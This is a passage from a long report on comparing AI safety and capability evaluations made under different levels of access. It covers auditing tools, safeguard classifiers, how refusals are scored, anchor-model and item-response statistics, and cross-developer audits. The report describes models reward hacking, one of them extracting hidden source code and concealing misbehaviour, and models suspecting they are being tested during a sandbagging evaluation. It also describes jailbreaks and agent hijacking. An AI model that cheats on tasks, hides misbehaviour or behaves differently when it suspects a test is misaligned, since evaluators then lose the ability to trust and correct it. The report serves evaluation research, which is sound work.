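| Plus the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affected the decision. It helped in all three groups, but reading the model's explanation worked at least as well when that explanation was truthful. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, made almost no difference. Zhong and colleagues found that its output mostly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the model used them to decide.

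They also derived a limit on what any internal tool can add:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the *conditional mutual information*, the amount of information the tool's output provides about the new decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the ten decisions, the explanation and the new case. If I is zero, the tool cannot help. If I is 0.005 nats (a unit of information), the gain is at most 5 percentage points. The lower limit of zero applies to an ideal auditor, who can always ignore useless output, but Claude Haiku 4.5 evidently could not ignore it.

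The benefit of internal access also depended on the number of queries. When the agent saw three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching's lead over decisions alone grew to about 10 points for models with no explanation or a false one. White-box access therefore helps more when an evaluator can sample only a few decisions, and two audits with the same access may benefit from it by different amounts.

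### How far prepared models resemble ordinary ones

These results would carry over to commercial models only if prepared models behaved like commercial ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the training that prepares them often does damage that researchers overlook. Two models with the same planted quirk both showed it 71 per cent of the time, but one of them got stuck repeating itself in ordinary conversation.

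Wang and colleagues also examined 80 of the *Pando* models. Chat quality had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's. The naturalness of the models' reasoning had fallen to 46.7 per cent, on a scale where 100 means that a judge cannot tell it from the original's. They then retrained the models with a method that contrasts good and bad answers, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens performed poorly in *Pando* partly because the models were damaged.

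Other features of prepared models make white-box tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow topic leaves readable traces in the activations, which a fault that emerged gradually in ordinary training might not. Taylor and colleagues note a similar problem with their own result, because a password-locked model may recover its abilities more easily than one that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to. Because these experiments may overstate or understate the effect of access, they cannot be used to correct for it on a commercial model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also leaves open whether gains measured in auditing games carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

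### The same model with and without its safeguards

Developers compare levels of access on real models when they test a model before and after adding safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, have identical weights. Fable 5, the public version, also has classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity and other dangerous subjects to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score about the same in areas where the classifiers are not triggered.

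Removing the safeguards raises the measured danger in some subjects and leaves it unchanged in others. Fable 5's cybersecurity score measures the model with its safeguards, while Mythos 5's measures the bare model. If the underlying model became much better at hacking, Mythos 5's score would rise, but Fable 5's would barely change as long as the classifiers kept catching the requests. The scores of any deployed system and its bare model differ in the same way.

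Outsiders without access to the unprotected model have to approximate its score. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, used chemistry questions too harmless to trigger filters. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, each answered 70 to 75 per cent correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50 per cent and o1 with less than 15 per cent. A test of knowledge alone would have rated the two as equally dangerous, and if only refusals had been tested, o1 would have scored level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which knew much less chemistry. For this reason, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous abilities, separates knowledge, refusal and harm. It also notes that a harm score covers only the requests a model answered.

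Evaluators also have to decide how to score refusals in a test of ability. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) explains that counting a refusal as zero measures the model as deployed, while leaving it out measures how the model performs when it complies. The choice can reverse a ranking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on very advanced biology questions. On the questions each model answered, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 57.2. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16 per cent of the questions, and GPT-5.5 only 4.9. If refusals count as zero, GPT-5.4 falls to about 48 per cent and GPT-5.5 stays above 50. Leaving refusals out is also flawed, because the two models are then scored on different sets of questions.

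The same evaluation contains a clear example of the scrutiny asymmetry. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful biology requests than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.5's biological content filters for SecureBio's tests, while GPT-5.4's refusals included those made by its safety classifiers. SecureBio concluded that the comparison did not clearly show how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such requests once deployed, although a lower refusal rate would normally count against a model.

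Some evaluations mix the two conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's hacking skills. Its experts used the launch version and switched to a version with reduced refusals when the launch version refused. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous abilities, but the result doesn't measure either version on its own.

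### Reading how a model got its score

An automated scorer often checks only whether the final result passes. A reviewer with the full transcript can also see how the model reached that result, and sometimes lowers the score because of it. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon much as AISI does, but uses a 50 per cent success rate instead of 80 per cent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag runs that may contain *reward hacking* (passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it). Several people then check the flagged runs.

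The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that it fell to about 6 hours when reviewers stopped counting successes obtained by reward hacking. The review exposed misbehaviour but also made the model look less capable, so a reader interested in dangerous abilities would find the revised figure more reassuring.

The effect was even larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had access to its raw reasoning and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

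| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but they show how reviewing one model's results but not the other's could mislead. Comparing GPT-5.4's unreviewed estimate of 13 hours with GPT-5.6 Sol's reviewed estimate of 11.3 hours would suggest that the newer model was slightly less capable. With both reviewed, the estimates are about 6 and 11.3 hours, so the newer model appears more capable, though the wide interval makes even that order uncertain.

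### A good score and a suspicious model

Access to a model's reasoning can also leave a score unchanged but weaken the conclusion drawn from it. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag by indicating that a high score might block its deployment or lead developers to remove the ability being tested. The model still answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly, so it passed when judged by its answers alone.

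Apollo's reviewers then read the reasoning. In 52 per cent of these samples, they found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, and it sometimes named the kind of test. They found no such signs in the matching samples without the incentive. The reasoning does not establish whether GPT-5.5 answered honestly because it recognised the test or for unrelated reasons. If it did so because it recognised the test, its answers are weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. An evaluator who had only the answers would have reported the same 99.6 per cent without seeing any signs that the model suspected a test.

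The system card gives broader evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps monitors. OpenAI had AI monitors infer facts about a model's behaviour from different parts of its output, and those that saw the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. However, the reasoning did not always show what influenced the answer. In one health test, GPT-5.5 treated a patient's self-diagnosis with suspicion in its reasoning and did not cite it as evidence, yet was still more likely to give that diagnosis as its answer.

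A drop in a model's expressed suspicion that it is being tested is hard to interpret. Apollo warned that lower expressed awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol could mean "this awareness is less visible to evaluators", according to the news site Forkast.

METR draws a similar lesson from the faults it found in GPT-5.6 Sol, which included cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring caught these faults and that OpenAI shared the incidents, because this suggests OpenAI would also have noticed more serious misalignment. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to evade detection. METR argues that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell real improvement from better concealment, and traditional pre-release tests do not provide that access.

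## Statistical attempts to link scores from different protocols

Few evaluators get the kind of access that METR asks for. Most have to work with existing scores from different protocols and would like to put them on a common scale. They can retest every model using only the access that all the developers allow, convert scores using models tested under both protocols, or report only the rankings that hold under any reasonable protocol, without exact scores.

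### Testing at the lowest shared access

The evaluator uses only the forms of access that every developer permits. If the group includes Claude Fable 5.2, the evaluator cannot use log-probabilities or choose the temperature. Every model then gets the same requests, number of attempts, token budget and judge.

In what OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators calls a controlled comparison, the tasks, scoring and budget stay fixed, and all the models use one harness or a few standard ones chosen in advance. In strong elicitation, by contrast, each system gets the best tools and harness that a capable user would have. Strong elicitation is better evidence of what one system can do, but if two systems had different optimised set-ups, OpenAI wants the result labelled as a comparison of whole systems.

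Testing all models at the lowest shared level of access removes the score differences caused by the protocol, so developers no longer get worse scores for giving auditors more access. However, it also finds fewer faults. In the *AuditBench* experiments, the AI investigator succeeded in about a third of audits with chat alone and more than half with its best tool. If the same rates applied to two commercial models, a chat-only comparison would treat them equally but miss nearly two-thirds of the faults in each.

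The level of access shared by all models can also fall over time. If a new model has no temperature setting, the evaluator must either exclude that model or retest all the others without the setting. One developer's restrictions can therefore weaken the evidence about every developer's models.

Findings from deeper access can go in a separate list that states the level of access used for each one. Suppose fine-tuning restores a dangerous ability in an open model, and a closed model's developer does not allow fine-tuning. The closed model's entry should read "not tested", because a blank would look like a clean result. The list cannot be used to rank the two models, but it is useful to anyone deciding whether to deploy the open one. Some readers will still judge the open model more harshly because its list is longer, so this approach does not completely remove the disadvantage of being open.

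### Linking through anchor models

Suppose that higher scores mean safer models, and that an evaluator has these results:

| Model | Likelihood score | Sampling score | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model A | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Open model B | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Closed model C | Unavailable | 68 | Unknown |
| Open model D | 74 | Not tested | Unknown |

If C's offset lies between those of the anchors, A and B, its likelihood score is between 72 and 76. D scored 74, so C could be either safer or less safe than D. The evaluator could find out by sampling from D and comparing the result with C's 68. Conversion is only worth attempting when that is impossible, for example because only D's published score remains.

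A straight line through the two anchors gives C a likelihood score of 73.3, just below D. This looks precise, but a line passes exactly through any two points, so the fit gives no indication of how wrong the prediction might be. Even the range from 72 to 76 is too narrow, because a third model's offset could easily fall outside the range of the first two. The usual formula for predicting one new offset from n anchors is

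predicted offset = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the anchors' offsets and t is a multiplier that grows when there are few anchors. Here the mean is 6 and s is 2.8, which puts C at 74. The table shows the 95 per cent margin around that figure if the mean and s stay the same as the evaluator adds anchors.

| Anchor models | Margin in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±44 |
| 3 | ±14 |
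| 5 | ±8.6 |
| 10 | ±6.7 |
| 20 | ±6.1 |
| Unlimited | ±5.5 |

Two anchors give almost no information about C. Adding a few more helps a great deal because the evaluator can then estimate how much offsets vary, but adding more than about ten helps little. The remaining margin of 5.5 points comes from real differences in how models respond to the change of protocol, so more anchors can reduce it only if they reveal a pattern. For instance, if models that write longer answers have larger offsets, the evaluator can use the length of C's answers to predict its offset.

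The formula also assumes that C resembles the anchors. Suppose 20 open models have offsets that average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives an interval of 71.9 to 76.1 for C's likelihood score. But C might have a filter that blocks some harmless questions, which would lower its sampling score but not a likelihood score taken from the bare model. If C's true offset were 14, its likelihood score would be 82. Adding another hundred open models without such a filter would narrow the interval slightly, but it would still exclude 82.

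METR (2026) saw something similar when it recalculated time horizons without the publicly available tasks, about 15 per cent of its suite. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. An evaluator who had used the other models as anchors would have predicted a new horizon of about 11 hours or more for Opus 4.6. METR traced the drop mainly to a few optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done unusually well.

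The best anchors for a closed model are probably other models from the same developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but its successors do not, and some of the GPT-6 models still return them with reasoning off. Scoring these models under both protocols could show how the change affects each developer's models, though an older or smaller model may differ from the newest.

An evaluator can test a conversion formula by leaving out all of one developer's models, fitting the formula to the rest and checking how well it predicts the missing scores. Leaving out one model at a time would make the predictions look too good, because the scores of the developer's other models are a strong guide to the missing one. METR uses this method to check its own curves, but it leaves out whole families of tasks, because the same problem arises with related tasks.

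### Item response theory

Anchor models link total scores. *Item response theory* links tests through the individual questions, or items. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 2. The *Rasch model* is a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination.

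In a safety test, the items could be harmful requests, and a safe response would count as correct. A model's ability would then be its safety, and a difficult item would be a request that only the safest models answer safely.

Two tests that share some items can be put on the same scale by holding the difficulties of those items fixed and estimating the others relative to them. A model that takes both tests can also link them. Suppose a model scores 73 per cent on Test 1 and 50 per cent on Test 2, and the items within each test are equally difficult. With a discrimination of 1, Test 2 is one unit harder. If a second model takes only Test 2 and scores 73 per cent, it is one unit more able than the first, and the formula predicts that it would score 88 per cent on Test 1.

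The prediction assumes that Test 2 is one unit harder for every model. If the difference in difficulty varied between models, the prediction would be wrong, just as it would be for anchor models.

Shared items are of little use when the protocols differ. The diary question has the same wording whether it is scored by likelihood or answered in free text, but it may be much harder in one form than in the other. Treating the two forms as one item would assume that the protocol has no effect. It is safer to treat them as two items and estimate a difficulty for each, but then only models tested under both protocols can connect the scales, which excludes closed models that allow only one.

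### Capability benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI has built a common scale for tests of ability, working with researchers at Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models with results on three or fewer benchmarks were excluded so that the benchmarks had more models in common.

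The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 66 per cent for GPT-5.

The formula fitted the scores fairly well, explaining an average of 71 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. Capability also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85.

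The main assumption is that one number can describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues accept that this is not strictly true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Errors that vary by developer are a particular problem for comparisons across access levels, because the level of access also depends on the developer.

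The formula also has no term for the protocol. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself with consistent settings, but many scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. When a model had several results under different settings, the researchers kept the highest. If a developer's results mostly came from protocols that tend to raise scores, the formula could overestimate the capability of that developer's models.

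Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two later projects built similar scales:

- *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to existing test results and ranked 74 models in much the same order as Epoch AI, with a rank correlation of 0.84. For each model and benchmark, it used the harness that gave the highest success rate.
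- *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) placed models on a scale using 40 items from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The typical uncertainty in a model's position was 0.12, on a scale where the standard deviation between models is 1.

The agreement between *Messier* and Epoch AI suggests that the order does not depend much on the choice of benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that protocols do not affect the order, since both projects favour a model's best available result. Similarly, the figure of 0.12 covers random noise in the scores, but not a bias that affects all of a developer's results.

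None of Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or resists jailbreaks. The closest is Cybench, which measures hacking skill. Gringras tried to combine several safety tests into one score, but the result was too imprecise to show whether a common scale would work for safety.

### Where TruthfulQA did not fit

A leaderboard of open models provides a more direct test of whether a safety-related benchmark belongs on a general scale. Federiakin analysed 3,792 models on the first version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, which averaged scores from six benchmarks (*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, 2025). *Factor analysis* estimates how much of each benchmark's variation comes from a single underlying factor. A benchmark's *loading* is its correlation with that factor, and the loading squared is the share of variation the factor explains.

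| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 0.997 | 0.5% |
| WinoGrande | Common sense in sentences | 0.957 | 8.3% |
| HellaSwag | Common-sense inference | 0.932 | 13.2% |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.918 | 15.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.740 | 45.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.652 | 57.5% |

The general factor did not explain more than half of the variation in TruthfulQA scores. Models that scored higher on HellaSwag than the factor predicted tended to score lower than predicted on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56 between the unexplained parts. Federiakin suggests that loosely defined common sense may conflict with factual accuracy. A difference in answer format is an unlikely explanation, because all the leaderboard's questions were multiple choice, according to the paper.

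A combined scale built from these six tests would give TruthfulQA almost no weight. Based on the published figures, a percentage point on ARC counts more than 100 times as much as a point on TruthfulQA in Federiakin's formula for estimating the general factor. A model could therefore become much less truthful with almost no change in its position on the scale. That is reasonable for a scale of general ability, but it would be a serious fault in a scale used to judge safety.

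The single factor did not describe the data well, even though most of the loadings were high. The RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.304, and values above 0.08 count as poor. Allowing for two extra links between benchmarks lowered it only to 0.209. GSM8K also fit badly, so a bad fit does not show that a benchmark measures something related to safety. The study included only one truthfulness test and no closed models, so it cannot show that safety tests in general have a factor of their own.

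Federiakin's analysis of the leaderboard's second version shows that the scoring method can change the apparent structure of the results. The leaderboard offers raw scores and scores corrected for lucky guesses. The correction raised the unexplained variation in GPQA, a test of expert scientific knowledge, from 28.7 to 57.5 per cent, although the models' answers were the same. It also improved the reliability of the combined estimate from 0.58 to 0.79.

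The two versions of the leaderboard use different tests, so their averages are not comparable. Federiakin proposes linking them by holding the difficulty of shared tasks constant, and names the Big-Bench collection as a possible source of those tasks. However, the paper lists Big-Bench tasks only for the second version. Without shared tasks, the link would have to rely on models tested on both versions.

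### Measuring earlier models again

When METR changed its protocol, it repeated the measurements. It published its first time horizons in March 2025, then enlarged its task set and moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect. OpenAI's playbook cites this as good practice because METR reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up. METR's results page lists the old and new estimates separately, as Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. Readers can compare older and newer models within the 1.1 series without a conversion formula.

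Retesting a model usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, because it makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs per model. Outsiders cannot retest a closed model once its developer has withdrawn it. Some differences remain even within a series, because METR chooses each model's harness after trials on a small set of practice tasks.

If only the calculation changes, the evaluator can reuse the old results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting and recalculated time horizons from its recorded success rates. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on earlier ones. An adjustment based only on the earlier models would therefore have been too small for the newest.

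METR's method is itself close to item response theory:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so it can fit each model separately. The scale then depends on whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI.

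In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard, but outside that range difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

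The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 per cent of people's attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the ratio between two models unchanged, so comparisons between models can be more reliable than the horizons themselves.

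METR warns on its current results page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 tasks. Harder tasks could extend the range, but comparing an estimate from them with one from the 1.1 series would mix two sets of tasks. Measuring the difference between two models requires testing both on the same set.

### Rankings that hold under every protocol

An evaluator who cannot retest models or convert their scores may still be able to rank some of the models. The evaluator first decides which protocols are *admissible*, meaning that a reasonable evaluator might have used them. One model ranks above another only if it scores higher under every admissible protocol. Other pairs stay unranked, so the result is a *partial ordering*.

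In the anchor example, suppose the evaluator assumes that C's offset lies between 4 and 8. C then ranks below A, which scored 80, and above B, which scored 70, but the evaluator still cannot rank it against D.

Li and colleagues provide a simple test for such rankings, the flip rate. It is zero exactly when no admissible setting reverses the order of two models, though some settings may produce a tie. They also counted how many of the six possible orders of their three models appeared on each benchmark. The narrower set in the table leaves out the highest temperature, 0.7, and the prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

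| Benchmark | Orders under all settings | Orders under the narrower set |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 5 | 4 |
| BBQ | 4 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 5 | 4 |
| XSTest | 6 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 | 2 |

Three models can be ranked in six orders, and a given model ranks above another in only three of them. If a benchmark produces four or more orders, then, ties aside, no pair of models keeps the same ranking throughout. Across all settings, CrowS-Pairs is the only benchmark where a pair could have done so. Across the narrower set of settings, a pair could also have done so on BBQ, and no pair reversed on CrowS-Pairs.

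A partial ordering therefore depends on who decides which protocols are admissible. Adding a protocol can remove a ranking but never create one, so a developer has a reason to argue for more protocols after a result it dislikes and fewer after one it likes. Li and colleagues prevented that kind of selection by fixing their settings before they saw the results.

The rule needs to be stricter when two models' scores come from different protocols. One model's lowest score under any protocol must be above the other's highest, so winning under each protocol separately is not enough. In Zhang's experiment with 12 wordings of a judge's instructions, DeepSeek V3 ranks last whenever all six models share a wording. But if each model's score could come from a different wording, the published ranges separate only 5 of the 15 pairs of models. In those pairs, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 are each less safe than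 GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less safe than MiniMax M2.

If nobody can obtain a closed model's likelihood score, that score could in principle be anything from 0 to 100, which would leave the model unranked against almost all others. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the model's offset, and readers need to see that assumption alongside the ranking.

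## Published third-party audits and the rules on access

Auditors have published comparisons of models that they could not examine in the same way. Whether each comparison is valid depends on which conditions differed and which model the difference favoured.

### Two developers test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. It left out o3-pro because of an API incompatibility, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, lists the conditions of Anthropic's tests.

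| Condition | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Claude through the public API; its own models with inside knowledge | OpenAI's models through the API, with no way to write the start of a reply |
| Safeguards | Some filters outside the models relaxed | Some filters outside the models relaxed |
| Settings | Claude's reasoning usually on, with some extra runs with it off | Text-based set-ups that did not follow OpenAI's advice for its API |
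| Attempts | In the main jailbreak test, 60 questions in about 20 variations each | In open-ended audits, 50 investigations per model of about 100 turns each |
| Scorer | Automated grader, with people checking many of the errors | Mostly Claude models |

OpenAI did not aim for an exact comparison, because it had different access to its own models and knew them much better. The main jailbreak test supports that caution. Both Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading a large selection of errors, OpenAI concluded that mistakes by the automated grader explained most of the gap. The grader tended to fail answers that redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. For example, when a landlord asked how to turn away certain tenants without saying so, the grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus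 4, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants.

The metric magnified the effect of these mistakes. OpenAI's main score, Goodness@0.1, covers only the tenth of jailbreak attempts that the grader rates most harmful. If a model answers every request safely but the grader wrongly gives 5 per cent of its answers the worst possible mark, the model averages 0.95 over all attempts but only 0.50 over the worst tenth, because half of the answers in that tenth are false alarms.

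Anthropic found o3 better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Claude models did much of the scoring, and the text-based set-ups may have handicapped OpenAI's reasoning models. Both conditions might have favoured Opus 4, which makes o3's lead more credible, but other conditions could have helped o3. Anthropic could not write the start of an OpenAI model's reply, which ruled out one way of drawing out bad behaviour. A model that struggles with an unfamiliar set-up may also fail to carry out a harmful plan and so look safer.

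The best-supported comparison concerns GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI found them clearly easier to jailbreak than the Claude models, and Anthropic found them much more likely to help with simulated misuse. The two companies used different prompts and scorers, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to make its own models look worse. Their results differed for o4-mini, which resisted OpenAI's jailbreaks well but often cooperated with misuse in Anthropic's tests.

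OpenAI tested how Claude handles conflicting instructions by replaying attacks that people had found while working with particular OpenAI models. Both Claude models slightly outperformed o3, but this result is harder to interpret because the test could not reveal weaknesses specific to Claude.

When asked factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts. As in SecureBio's biology tests, the ranking depends on how refusals are scored. Suppose one model declines 70 per cent of questions and gets half of the rest wrong, while another declines 10 per cent and gets a third of the rest wrong. The first gives false answers to 15 per cent of all questions and the second to 30 per cent, but an answer from the first is more likely to be false.

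### American closed models and Chinese open ones

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares Chinese open-weight models with leading American ones. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the test conditions in detail.

| Condition | US closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Cloud APIs | Downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers |
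| Safeguards in ability tests | Filters off, refusal training intact | No filters, refusal training intact |
| Safeguards in safety tests | Filters on, as for the public | No filters, as when users host the model themselves |
| Settings | Not given in full | For GLM-5.2, the developer's recommended settings and compressed weights |
| Attempts in the cyber jailbreak test | The best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model | The same |
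| Budget for writing exploits | 300 messages per task | The same |
| Scorer in jailbreak tests | AI judges | AI judges |

The comparison of hacking ability is fairly reliable. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent of the available points, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1 per cent, GPT-5.5 40.7 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent. Refusals probably do not explain GLM-5.2's low score, because it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in a separate test of its safeguards. Any refusals by the American models would have narrowed the gap.

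The mathematics results do not support a ranking. On three sets of competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5 and 98.6 per cent, and the other models scored between 95.0 and 100. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. The prompt therefore made at least as much difference as the choice of model. CAISI does not make clear whether every model received the prompt.

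In the safety tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. This is a sound comparison between an American product with its filters and a Chinese model downloaded and run without added filters. It does not show which network has the better safety training, and it does not cover Z.ai's own hosted service. CAISI did not test that service and warns that its results could differ, particularly on safety.

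The comparison may understate the risk from GLM-5.2's open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Using the same number of jailbreaks on each model does not guarantee equally strong attacks, because a public jailbreak may work on the models it was written for and fail on others. The best of the 30 jailbreaks for GLM-5.2 often made its answers less detailed. The cyber test also had only 30 requests, so a compliance rate of 50 per cent would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. CAISI took more care with its tests of *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to try to take over an AI agent. It chose the best attack for each model on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that a lucky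 result in the first set would not inflate the score.

An earlier CAISI evaluation found a much larger safety gap. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights instead of using the company's API.

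The difference between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to attribute to chance or a slightly stricter judge, but filters could account for much of it. If a filter blocked nine in ten harmful answers, a model with a rate of 80 per cent without it would score 8 per cent with it. A comparison with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model also included in the evaluation, would help show how much of the difference comes from filters, but the announcement gives only one combined figure for the American models.

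CAISI also has an institutional interest in the outcome. Its instructions include assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", and the announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". This interest is a good reason to want the results for each model and the conditions under which it was tested, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

When the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, CAISI reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. This finding concerns a single model, so it would hold even if every American model had been tested differently.

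### Reasoning from one developer but not another

AISI had access to the full reasoning of Anthropic's models, but not of GPT-5, when it tested whether the models would sabotage AI safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory.

Souly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 Preview was slightly less likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to show unprompted awareness that it was being tested. This comparison is fair because the auditors could read both models' reasoning. A similar comparison with GPT-5 would be unfair without access to its reasoning, because a model may mention its suspicions only there.

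In a second experiment, the missing reasoning did not prevent a comparison between developers, because the task required only a written answer. The auditors showed models records of AI agents at work and asked which came from real use and which from a test. All the models did little better than guessing.

Different auditors can also have different access to the same developer's models. CAISI received Claude models with their filters switched off, but several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate the public Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* attributes this to refusals and to the system's fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, and reports a fallback rate of 100 per cent on the benchmark ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score published under the name "Fable 5" would therefore be little evidence of the newer model's ability.

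### Matching the test to the claim

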